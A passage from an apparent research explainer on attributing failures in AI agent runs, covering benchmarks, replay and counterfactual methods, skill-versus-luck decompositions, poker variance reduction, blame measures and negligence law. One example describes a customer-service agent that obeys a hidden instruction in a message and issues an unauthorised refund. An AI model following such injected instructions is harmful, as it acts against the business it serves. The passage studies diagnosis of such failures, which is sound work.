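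Newer general-purpose models do at least as well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to name the step. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short runs and Opus 4.8 on the long ones.

| Method | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenTracer* | 37.3% | 20.7% |
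| Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best simply prompted model, Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of each part, and the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report correspond to 33 of 63 short runs and 11 of 28 long ones, so one long run changes their long-run score by 3.6 percentage points. Even so, the best methods fail on about half the short runs and most of the long ones.

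Some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, agreement on the step was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement on the agent was 0.72. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, and that language models appear weak at this task largely because benchmarks accept only one. Near misses are also common. On the long runs, Rafi and colleagues' best configuration found the exact step 29.1% of the time and came within five steps 49.1% of the time, which may be close enough for an engineer who plans to read that part of the transcript anyway.

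Incomplete records account for other misses. Who&When includes what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 natural failures with full inputs, tool logs and system settings. An investigating agent found the right step in 30.3% of these failures with the full records, but in only about 17% without the inputs and settings. An investigator who cannot see what the agent saw has trouble telling a faulty decision from a sound response to bad input.

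A convincing explanation is weak evidence that the investigator has found the right step. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real failures of agents that work from images, such as screenshots. The best system scored about 41 out of 100 for locating the source of the error, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. They also asked systems to trace how each error spread. GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts scored 85 out of 100 for how well the record supported them, but only 15 for how well they matched the events that human annotators identified.

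Zhao and colleagues then gave five models the annotators' diagnoses of the 270 failures and had them try to recover. Each model attempted each failure twice, once with a brief diagnosis and once with a detailed one, and about 31% of the 2,700 attempts succeeded. The models may have used good advice badly, so the failed attempts do not show that the diagnoses were wrong. But a person who labels a step "decisive" from a transcript is predicting that correcting it would have prevented the failure, and usually nobody has run the corrected version.

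### Planting the error

Injecting errors gives more reliable labels than reading transcripts. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), Bi and colleagues took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, introduced an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 labelled failures. The successful original is the counterfactual, so each label comes from comparing two runs instead of from a reader's opinion.

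The labels are sound, but planted errors can be unrealistically easy to spot. The researchers planted them by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step, which can leave traces in the text. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that processes each step separately. In two of the benchmark's eight text-based systems, which supply 3,587 of its 6,257 text runs, the classifier found the planted error 95% to 100% of the time from the agent's written reasoning alone.

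In one of those systems, the written reasoning also ended at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained language models on these labels, and the models scored almost perfectly. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9. This means the trained models had mostly learned to find where the text ended.

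The ranking of methods can reverse between planted and natural failures. Xu and Gao also examined a collection with 108 planted and 55 natural failures. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied overall at 50.3%. The classifier was ahead on the planted failures, 65.7% to 48.1%, and far behind on the natural ones, 20.0% to 54.5%. A team comparing only overall scores would not know which method worked better on its own incidents.

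*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a single method, which located 90.9% of the errors in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% in TraceElephant. The errors in Who&When Pro were planted, but that explains only part of the gap. Runs in Who&When Pro also have about 6 records each, compared with about 27 steps in TraceElephant, and the method had far more labelled failures to learn from in Who&When Pro. Still, 90% accuracy on planted errors is not a reason to expect 90% in a real postmortem.

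Planting errors also limits the kinds of causes that can be found. The error types in Who&When Pro cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, checking and coordination, which are all things an agent does. A tool trained on these labels therefore gets no examples where the correct answer is that nobody in the system erred.

### Running the alternative

Executed replay tests a suspected cause in the actual failed run. It has four steps:

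1. Restore the agent, its environment and its history to a point just before the suspected cause.
2. Continue without changing anything, to check that the restored run behaves like the original.
3. Restore the same point again, change one thing and continue.
4. Repeat both versions and compare how often they fail.

The repetitions are necessary because one success after a change could be luck.

Shah applies this to a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. To find the step that mattered, Shah's program keeps the recorded actions before a given step, has the same model choose again at that step, and lets the run continue. It does this many times for each step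 and measures how much the share of bad outcomes falls.

When the model chooses again at an early, irrelevant step, it also chooses again at every later step, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant step seems to have an effect. Shah's solution is to pick the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference, after which the agent is committed.

That rule can mislead when the cause is a random shock. Suppose the outage occurs at random, independently in each replay of the database run. Restarting from any step before the outage will then save the data about 99 times in 100, because the outage seldom recurs. If the latest such step is the command that started the migration, the rule will select that command even though it was harmless. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem because they use simulated tools that behave reproducibly.

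Besides having the model choose again, Shah's program lets an investigator force a particular action, edit the history, swap in a different model, or replace what the environment returned. The last change, which Who&When's definition leaves out, can test outside events directly, but the new response has to match the state of the world. If the investigator changes the outage message to "migration complete" but leaves the disk broken, the replay tests how the agent reacts to a false message, not what would have happened without an outage.

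Other programs intervene in different places. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer (2025) edits a plan or a message at a saved step and resumes from there. REFLECT (2026) inserts a message pointing out the suspected error and runs the agent again. For comparison, it also tests an uninformative message and a correction at the wrong step, to help show whether the agent improved because of the diagnosis or would have done so after any interruption.

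*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Halpern–Pearl account. It has a language model propose several small corrections to a step, and holds the step responsible if at least one leads to success. When chance affects the outcome, this test assigns responsibility too easily. If a run would succeed 20% of the time with no useful correction, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 67% of the time. Comparing the success rate of corrected runs with that of unchanged replays would remove most of this error.

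In tests by Chen and colleagues, letting the investigating agent check its suspicions by replaying the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The replays mostly changed a single step, and the agent tried only the candidates it had already picked out from the transcript.

Investigators can't safely replay an agent that sends real refunds, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects. For most incidents, investigators have to build a simulation, and their conclusions depend on how well it imitates the original services.

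### Whether the replay is faithful

The step researchers most often leave out is the second, continuing with nothing changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of how closely a method's restored runs matched the originals. They also had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failure. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent, and the other identified three. These counts are rough because the models saw only summaries of the papers, but they suggest that the practice is rare.

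Pakhomov and Nijkamp then returned to their experiment with randomly failing tools, which had 24 saved states from tasks in six domains. They verified each restored state with a hash, a short code computed from the saved data that changes if any of the data change. Every hash matched, but the runs that continued from the restored states differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

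The difference arose because the snapshots contained the task's data but not the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. A program usually draws these numbers in order from a sequence determined by a starting value, called the seed. After a restore, the program had the right seed but read from the wrong place in the sequence, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the place, all 24 continuations matched the original at both failure rates.

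The fault showed up only in a comparison with the original run, or with one rebuilt by repeating all the recorded actions from the start. Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed it, because five copies restored from the same snapshot with the same seed all began from the same wrong state and always agreed. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, since those never changed. In a second environment, copying the saved database files back had no effect, because the software kept using a version in memory and gave no error.

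Exact replay may be impossible when the agent's model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such hosted model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. With a hosted model, an investigator can at best show that restored and original runs fail at similar rates, which requires many runs of each.

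The experiment does not show how often a bad restore leads to a wrong diagnosis, but the risk is greatest when the suspected cause is itself a random event. Suppose an investigator restores the database run, adds a copy, and sees the data survive. If the snapshot omitted the place in the random sequence, the outage probably never happened in the replay, so the investigator can't tell whether the copy would have prevented the loss. The investigator could have caught this with the unchanged replay, because the data would have survived there too.

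Changing the agent's action in a replay can also change the outage, even if the investigator restores the random number generator's place in its sequence. If the agent makes a copy first, it calls an extra tool, and that call may use up a random number. Every later draw then shifts by one place, so the outage can hit a different call or not happen at all. The investigator can prevent this by giving the outage its own random sequence or by writing it into the replay at a fixed point.

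The fixed point can be a time or a stage of the work, and the choice can change the answer. Making the copy first delays the migration, so an outage set for ten past two might strike before the migration begins. An outage set for the moment when half the records have moved would strike whenever the agent reached that stage. Only the second version tests whether the copy would have protected the data during the migration.

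## How much of a loss comes from the decision and how much from chance?

An investigator can divide the loss between the skipped copy and the outage, which the but-for test cannot do, by tracking the expected result through the run. The decision accounts for any change in the expected result when the agent acts, and chance accounts for any change when the environment responds, so no part of the loss is counted twice.

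*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) turns this idea into an exact formula. It begins with two people who each buy a ticket in a fair lottery. One wins a million dollars, but both choices of numbers had the same expected value, so the difference between the two results is all luck.

### An exact split of one run

The formula uses these quantities:

- sₜ is the state at step t, meaning everything that bears on what can happen next. s₀ is the state at the start.
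- aₜ is the action the agent takes in that state.
- rₜ is the reward at step t. Costs are negative rewards.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. For a short task it can be set to 1, which means no discount.
- G is the return, the total of all the rewards in the run, each multiplied by γᵗ.
- V(s) is the average return from state s onwards for an agent that follows a chosen baseline policy.
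- Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the baseline policy afterwards.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action, or how much better it is than the baseline policy's average. This is the skill term.
- B(s, a, s′) is V(s′), the value of the state that actually followed, minus the average value of all the states that could have followed. This is the luck term.

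Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary player, "nature", who picks the next state with fixed probabilities. B is then nature's advantage, just as A is the agent's.

It follows from these definitions that at every step:

rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Now multiply each step's equation by γᵗ and add them all up. The rewards on the left add up to G. Every V except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves:

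G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

So the return equals the expected return at the start, plus the skill in each action, plus the luck in each response.

Take an agent that copies the database in half of its migrations, and use its own policy as the baseline. Its expected return is the average of −2.2 and −10, or −6.1. Skipping the copy lowers the expected return to −10, so the skill term is −3.9. The outage then lowers it to −1,000, so the luck term is −990. The four possible runs divide as follows:

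| Run | Expected at start | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, no outage | −6.1 | +3.9 | +0.2 | −2 |
| Copied, outage | −6.1 | +3.9 | −19.8 | −22 |
| Skipped, no outage | −6.1 | −3.9 | +10 | 0 |
| Skipped, outage | −6.1 | −3.9 | −990 | −1,000 |

The skill term for skipping is −3.9 whether or not the outage happens, so the formula can also be used to identify the poor decision in runs that ended well. The luck terms for each action average zero over many migrations.

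In the failed run, luck makes up 99% of the loss even though the decision was plainly poor, so the shares of the loss don't measure blame. Luck's share is large because the outage is rare, which puts the actual result far from the average. If outages struck 30% of migrations, the same loss of 1,000 would divide into −154 expected, −146 skill and −700 luck.

The luck term also depends on what the agent did. The same outage gives a luck term of −990 without a copy and only −19.8 with one, because skipping the copy exposed the agent to a much larger loss. The formula counts that exposure against the agent only through the average. If a total loss would be worse for the database's owner than its price suggests, for example because the company might not survive it, the analyst should adjust the returns to reflect that before calculating the terms.

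### Choosing the baseline

The skill term changes with the baseline policy. For the same failed run:

| Baseline policy | Expected at start | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | −2.2 | −7.8 | −990 |
| Copies in 70% of migrations | −4.54 | −5.46 | −990 |
| Copies in half | −6.1 | −3.9 | −990 |
| Never copies | −10 | 0 | −990 |

When an investigator measures an agent's decisions against its own average, a consistently careless agent shows no misjudgment. An agent that never makes a copy does exactly as well as its average when it skips one, so the loss from its carelessness appears as a lower expected return instead. The same lapse also looks worse in an agent that usually makes copies than in one that makes them half the time. To judge whether a decision was poor, the investigator needs a standard from outside the agent.

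The luck term stays the same in this table only because the agent has nothing left to decide after the outage. It changes in the earlier variant, where the agent skips the copy and then restarts after the outage, overwriting recoverable records. Suppose stopping to recover them would have limited the total loss to 400 units instead of 1,000.

If the baseline agent always copies and always stops after an outage, the expected return is −2.2, skipping the copy contributes −1.8, the outage −396 and the restart −600. If the baseline agent copies half the time and restarts half the time, the four figures are −4.6, −2.4, −693 and −300. The outage contributes more to the loss in the second case because that baseline agent handles outages less well. With either baseline, the restart accounts for far more of the loss than the skipped copy.

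### Estimating the terms

The database example gives all the probabilities, but in practice an investigator has to estimate them. Pan and Schölkopf do this by searching for functions V, A and B that make the two sides of the formula match as closely as possible over many recorded runs. They require A to average zero over the baseline policy's actions in each state, and B to average zero over the states that could follow each action. The runs can come from a different agent than the baseline.

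They prove that the true values solve this problem, and that they are the only solution if the recorded agent had some chance of reaching every possible transition. Records from an agent that always copies therefore can't show the loss from skipping. A 1% outage rate satisfies the condition in principle, but a finite log may not contain an outage.

If 50 of the 100 migrations in a log were made without a copy, there is a 61% chance that no outage struck any of those 50. The recorded average loss would then be zero for skipping the copy and at least 2 units for making it, so the poor decision would look better. If an outage struck exactly one of the 50, the recorded average loss from skipping would be 20 units, twice the true figure. Estimating that average with a standard error of 1 unit takes about 9,900 migrations without a copy. It is usually better to get the outage rate from the provider,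 which sees far more migrations than one customer does, and multiply it by the size of the loss.

The condition on B also requires the probability of each possible next state, which is rarely known. Pan and Schölkopf train a separate neural network to approximate it, and they list the extra computation and tuning as a limitation of their method. A network trained on runs without an outage would have little basis for estimating the probability of an outage.

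The method was tested on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Including the luck term helped agents learn in games with random events and made no difference in games without them. This is some evidence that the estimates are useful, but these games have small boards and few actions. A language-model agent's state includes its whole transcript and the condition of every tool, so almost no state occurs twice.

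### Taking the luck out of poker results

Poker researchers have an advantage over investigators of outages because they know the probability of every card, but they still need a great many hands to tell skill from luck. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet). Professionals consider that a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

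*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to reach a conclusion from fewer poker hands. The analyst starts with a value function, which estimates how good each situation is for the player. For every card dealt, the analyst takes the average value over all the cards that could have been dealt, subtracts the value after the actual card, and adds the difference to the player's result. This correction lowers the result after a lucky card and raises it after an unlucky one. The analyst makes the same correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and also averages over the other private cards that player could have held.

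Each correction averages zero, so the corrected result is right on average even if the value function is poor. A better value function reduces the remaining variation. In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the method cut the standard deviation from 25.962 chips per hand to 8.095, about 69%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this is equivalent to having ten times as many hands. In a much smaller game with nearly perfect value estimates, the reduction was at least 99.8%. It fell to between 48% and 75% when one player called or raised at random, because the value function did not fit that style of play well.

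The correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. Over 10,000 hands against human professionals, the program Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The correction changed this to a win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25 (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

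With the right outage rate, correcting the migration results for chance alone would turn every run without a copy into −10 and every run with one into −2.2. Two runs, one of each kind, would then be enough to show which choice is better. But the corrections are guaranteed to average zero only if the analyst knows the odds. If the analyst believed that outages occur in 0.1% of migrations, the corrected results would be −1 without a copy and −2.02 with one. The results for each choice would still be the same in every run, but they would wrongly favor migrating without a copy.

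The full method would also remove the agent's own random choice. Every run of the agent that copies half the time would then come out at −6.1. That is the right figure for comparing this agent with another, but it doesn't show whether a particular decision was poor.

Kim and Sandholm also show that choosing the value function after seeing the results can produce false conclusions. Using the Pluribus hands, they adjusted the value function until the corrected results were as uniform as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other value functions, they could "prove" that any given player had won or had lost. They advise choosing the value function before looking at the data. For a postmortem, this means recording the estimated outage rate and the cost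 of a loss before the incident, or at least getting them from someone who doesn't know the outcome.

A weak value function can also make the estimate less precise without any manipulation. When Kim and Sandholm trained one on only 1,000 hands at a time, the standard error for Pluribus rose from 88 without the correction to 99 with it. Giving less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain lowered the standard error to 75.

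### Luck as a share of the variation

Some researchers measure luck over many runs as the share of variation in results that comes from chance. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, analysed 150,000 hands of poker played against the program DeepStack. They found that the cards alone typically explained 0% to 2% of the variation in a player's profit per hand. Most of the rest came from the players' random choices and from how those choices combined with the cards. Cloud and Laber warn that their measure leaves out the luck in players' random choices, so the small figure does not mean poker involves little luck.

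For the agent that makes a copy in half its migrations, the outage alone explains about 52% of the variation in cost, and the decision alone explains 0.3%. The remaining 48% comes from the combination of the two, since an outage causes a large loss only when there is no copy. Luck accounts for 99% of the loss in the failed run but only about half of the variation over many runs. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports one in a postmortem should say whether it describes the single run or the variation over many runs.

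### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, builds on the Halpern–Pearl account of causes to measure how much an outcome depended on an action, regardless of how bad the outcome was. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that action. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1.

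The skipped copy has responsibility 1 for the lost data, because making the copy would have saved the data with nothing else changed. The outage also has responsibility 1, so degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. If the agent had deleted the only copy at the same moment as the outage destroyed the disk, each event would have responsibility 1/2.

Unlike responsibility, which depends on what actually happened, blame depends on what the agent knew beforehand. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the agent's average responsibility across all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by probability. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. In the database case, skipping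 the copy would cause a loss in 1% of the situations the agent considered possible, so its blame is 0.01.

This result depends on whether the agent is judged by what it knew or by what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but high given what the doctor should have known from the medical literature and a blood pressure test. Similarly, if a warning on the storage provider's status page meant that an outage that afternoon was 50% likely, an agent that should have read it has blame 0.5 for skipping the copy.

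The warning also moves much of the loss from luck to skill, because the agent failed to collect that information. With a 50% chance of an outage, the expected loss is 12 units if the agent copies and 500 if it skips copying. Against a baseline that always copies, the skill term grows from −7.8 to −488, and the luck term shrinks from −990 to −500.

This measure of blame does not reflect whether a decision was worthwhile, so a plainly poor decision can score as low as 0.01. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and available alternatives. If a copy had cost 50 units instead of 2, skipping it would have been sensible, and the blame would still be 0.01. The investigator still has to compare expected values to judge the decision.

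### Sharing one effect among several causes

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. The analyst adds the players one at a time, notes how much each one changes the result, and averages each player's changes over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total change.

For the lost database, the two "players" are the skipped copy and the outage, and the starting point is a migration with a copy and no outage, which has a loss of 2 units. Adding the skipped copy first reduces the loss by 2 units, while adding it after the outage increases the loss by 978. Its share is the average of those two changes, 488 units. The outage increases the loss by 20 units if added first and 1,000 if added second, so its share is 510. The two shares add up to 998 units, the difference in loss between the failed run and the starting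 point.

This provides a rule for dividing the loss, which the but-for test lacks, but the resulting shares still don't measure misjudgment. They would be the same if outages struck one migration in a million, even though spending 2 units on a copy would then be a waste.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study cases where part of an action's effect comes through what others do next. They use a simulation of a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

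The first step in explaining that effect is to leave the original treatment in place but have the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have if the treatment had changed. This accounts for 45.6% of the effect. The second step is to let the new treatment change the patient's condition as well, which adds the other 54.4%. The last step is to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value.

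Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician could be expected to predict how a treatment affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision, because the other 26.5% of its effect runs through the AI's later recommendations. An investigator could use the same reasoning when one AI agent's mistake causes most of its damage through another agent's reaction.

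Their second experiment shows that an investigator using this method might overlook an agent that only gives orders. A language model instructed two simulated workers who collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one worker pick up a different object, the language model changed its delivery instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because it could not act on the environment directly. The method attributed all of the effect that passed through the agents to the worker who carried out the new instructions.

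The results also depend on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from logs. Two models of the environment can predict outcomes equally well but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between these models by assuming that chance affects outcomes in an orderly way, and they acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions.

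### Credit for each action in a long run

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, July 2026) applies the Shapley value to all the actions in a single run. Its program replaces some of the agent's actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy and simulates what would have followed. It reuses the recorded events wherever the state and action match the original run and draws new events where they differ.

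They tested this in a simulated 100-step task designed to separate skill from luck. The agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns a reward of 1 or nothing. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward, whatever the agent does later. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and then finish correctly. Good credit assignment should therefore give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and give the first action more credit for choosing skill than for choosing luck. Only their method did both when they compared it with earlier ones.

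Li and colleagues then trained agents with these credits, 50 times for each setting. Without added noise in the rewards, several of the ten older methods learned the task at least as reliably as theirs. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method succeeded more often than all the others. In a related task with even more noise, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, their method succeeded in every run, while two standard training methods succeeded in about 58% and 5% of runs.

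The credit for a single run can still depend heavily on luck. In the database example, with a baseline that always copies, replacing the skipped copy also means redrawing whether an outage occurs. The failed run therefore receives a credit of −1,000 + 2.2, or −997.8, while a run that skips the copy and meets no outage receives +2.2. Averaged over all the runs without a copy, the credit is −7.8, the same as the skill term. Training depends on this average, but an investigator who took −997.8 from one failed run as the size of the agent's mistake would overstate it by a factor of more than 100.

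The credit each step receives also depends on the baseline agent used for comparison. In a small maze, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was an agent that moved at random, every step received a similar amount of credit. When the baseline agent already knew how to walk towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, and the credit went to steps such as picking up the key and opening the door.

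Like other replay methods, this one needs a simulator that can restart from any point in the run. Li and colleagues also assume that the random events at different steps are independent. An outage at a storage provider can violate that assumption, because the fault that slows the first request may also cause the tenth to fail.

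## When does the law treat a harm as foreseeable?

Courts separate carelessness from bad luck mainly through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so anyone suing over a failed run must sue a company, usually the developer that built the agent or the deployer that put it to work. The court then has to decide whether that company should have designed, tested, restricted or supervised the agent differently.

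### Duty, breach and proximate cause

To win an American negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. The breach must be a cause in fact, which courts usually check with the but-for test. The link must also be close enough to justify liability, which lawyers call proximate cause. Foreseeability plays no part in the but-for test, but Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, describes how courts consider it at three other points:

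- Duty: a judge decides whether the defendant had a legal obligation to take care. In most states, this depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to someone like the claimant.
- Breach: a jury decides whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harms were.
- Proximate cause: a jury decides whether the injury that occurred was of the same general kind as the foreseeable ones.

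American judges have disagreed about whether foreseeability should help determine duty since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from duty, but most states have kept it there. The choice matters because a claimant who loses on duty never reaches a jury.

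A claim over the lost database might fail at this stage for a different reason. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a business that loses its records usually has to rely on its contract. To see how the other stages work, suppose the database belongs to a hospital and the missing records lead to a patient's injury. The figures stay the same, but "units" now also include the harm to the patient.

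### Judge Hand's formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 federal appeals court decision. A tug's crew had let several barges drift loose in New York harbour. One struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull, and the barge sank with its cargo. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. An attendant could not have prevented the collision, but could have noticed the leak and called nearby tugs to pump out the water. Similarly, a database backup limits what an outage destroys, even though it can't prevent the outage.

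Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

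In the migration, the burden of making a copy (B) is 2 units and the probability of loss (P) is 1%. L is 980 units, the difference between losing 1,000 without a copy and 20 with one. P × L is therefore 9.8 units, which exceeds B, so skipping the copy is negligent under Hand's formula. The margin of 7.8 units matches the expected-value comparison because the two calculations are the same.

Whether a migration was negligent does not depend on whether an outage struck. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they exposed others to the same dangers. By the same reasoning, the 990 migrations in 1,000 that finished safely without a copy were as negligent as the other 10, although nobody can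 sue over them.

The verdict depends heavily on the outage rate, and it reverses if P is below 2/980, or about 0.2%. An operator who reasonably estimated the rate at 0.1% would expect a copy to save 0.98 units for every 2 spent, so skipping it would be sensible. The outcome of a lawsuit could therefore depend on an outage rate that neither side has measured.

An operator's records will seldom settle the question. The operator would need about 1,470 migrations without an outage to conclude with 95% confidence that the outage rate was below the threshold. The jury also has to estimate the rate after learning that an outage happened, which makes a low estimate harder to believe.

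These figures are for evaluating the agent's choice, but the defendant is a company with different precautions available. Suppose the deployer could spend 500 units on a migration tool that won't start without a copy. The agent already copies in 70% of migrations, so the tool would change only the other 30% and save an average of 0.3 × 7.8, or 2.34 units, per migration. The savings would cover the tool's cost after about 214 migrations. The deployer could reasonably do without the tool if it planned ten migrations, but not if it planned thousands. In either case, it might still be negligent if it failed to add a line about copies to the agent's instructions, which costs almost nothing.

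*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies Hand's test similarly to deployers. Relying on an imperfect agent can be reasonable if more training or oversight would cost more than the improvement justifies. But the deployer must still choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it carefully.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is more useful to an investigator because it shows which estimates determine the answer.

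### Causing a harm without raising its risk

A careless act can cause an accident by coincidence. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a moving tram during a storm and injured its driver, who sued the town for leaving a dangerous tree standing. The town replied that he had been speeding. If he had driven more slowly, the tram would not have been under the tree when it fell.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted that the tram was at that spot at that moment because of its speed, but called this mere chance. The tram might have escaped if it had gone faster, or been hit by a different tree if it had gone slower. Although speeding was a but-for cause of the injury, it had not made such an accident more likely, so the driver could still recover damages.

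The same distinction applies to the agent that started its migration at two o'clock, ten minutes before the outage. Suppose its instructions forbade migrations before four, to keep the hospital's website fast during busy hours. Starting at two was then both a mistake and a but-for cause of the loss. But outages are no more common at two than at four, so the early start did not raise the risk of losing data. Skipping the copy raised that risk from zero to 1%, even though it had no effect on the outage.

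Raised risk can also help a claimant prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could show directly that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

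Ramakrishnan expects this reasoning to matter in AI cases. A claimant may be able to prove that a developer tested its agent too little, but not that more testing would have revealed the particular fault. The inference lets the case reach a jury without that proof. The inference is weaker when the accident would have been common even without the negligence. If undertesting raised the rate of some failure from 10% to 11%, only about one failure in eleven would be due to it.

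### Foreseeable kinds of harm

A defendant who is careless about one danger may cause a different kind of harm. In 1951, the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, and their sparks set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil. The fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but not that it would burn on water. In 1961, the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators were not liable for the fire because the damage had to be of a kind they could have foreseen.

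Five years later, the same court reached the opposite result about the same fire. This time the owners of two damaged ships had sued, and the judge in their case found that a fire was foreseeable, though very unlikely. The Privy Council held the operators liable because a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk of a serious fire when stopping the spill cost nothing. The wharf's owners could not easily have argued that a fire was foreseeable, since their own welders had kept working above the oil. A court's finding on foreseeability can therefore depend on what the parties choose to prove.

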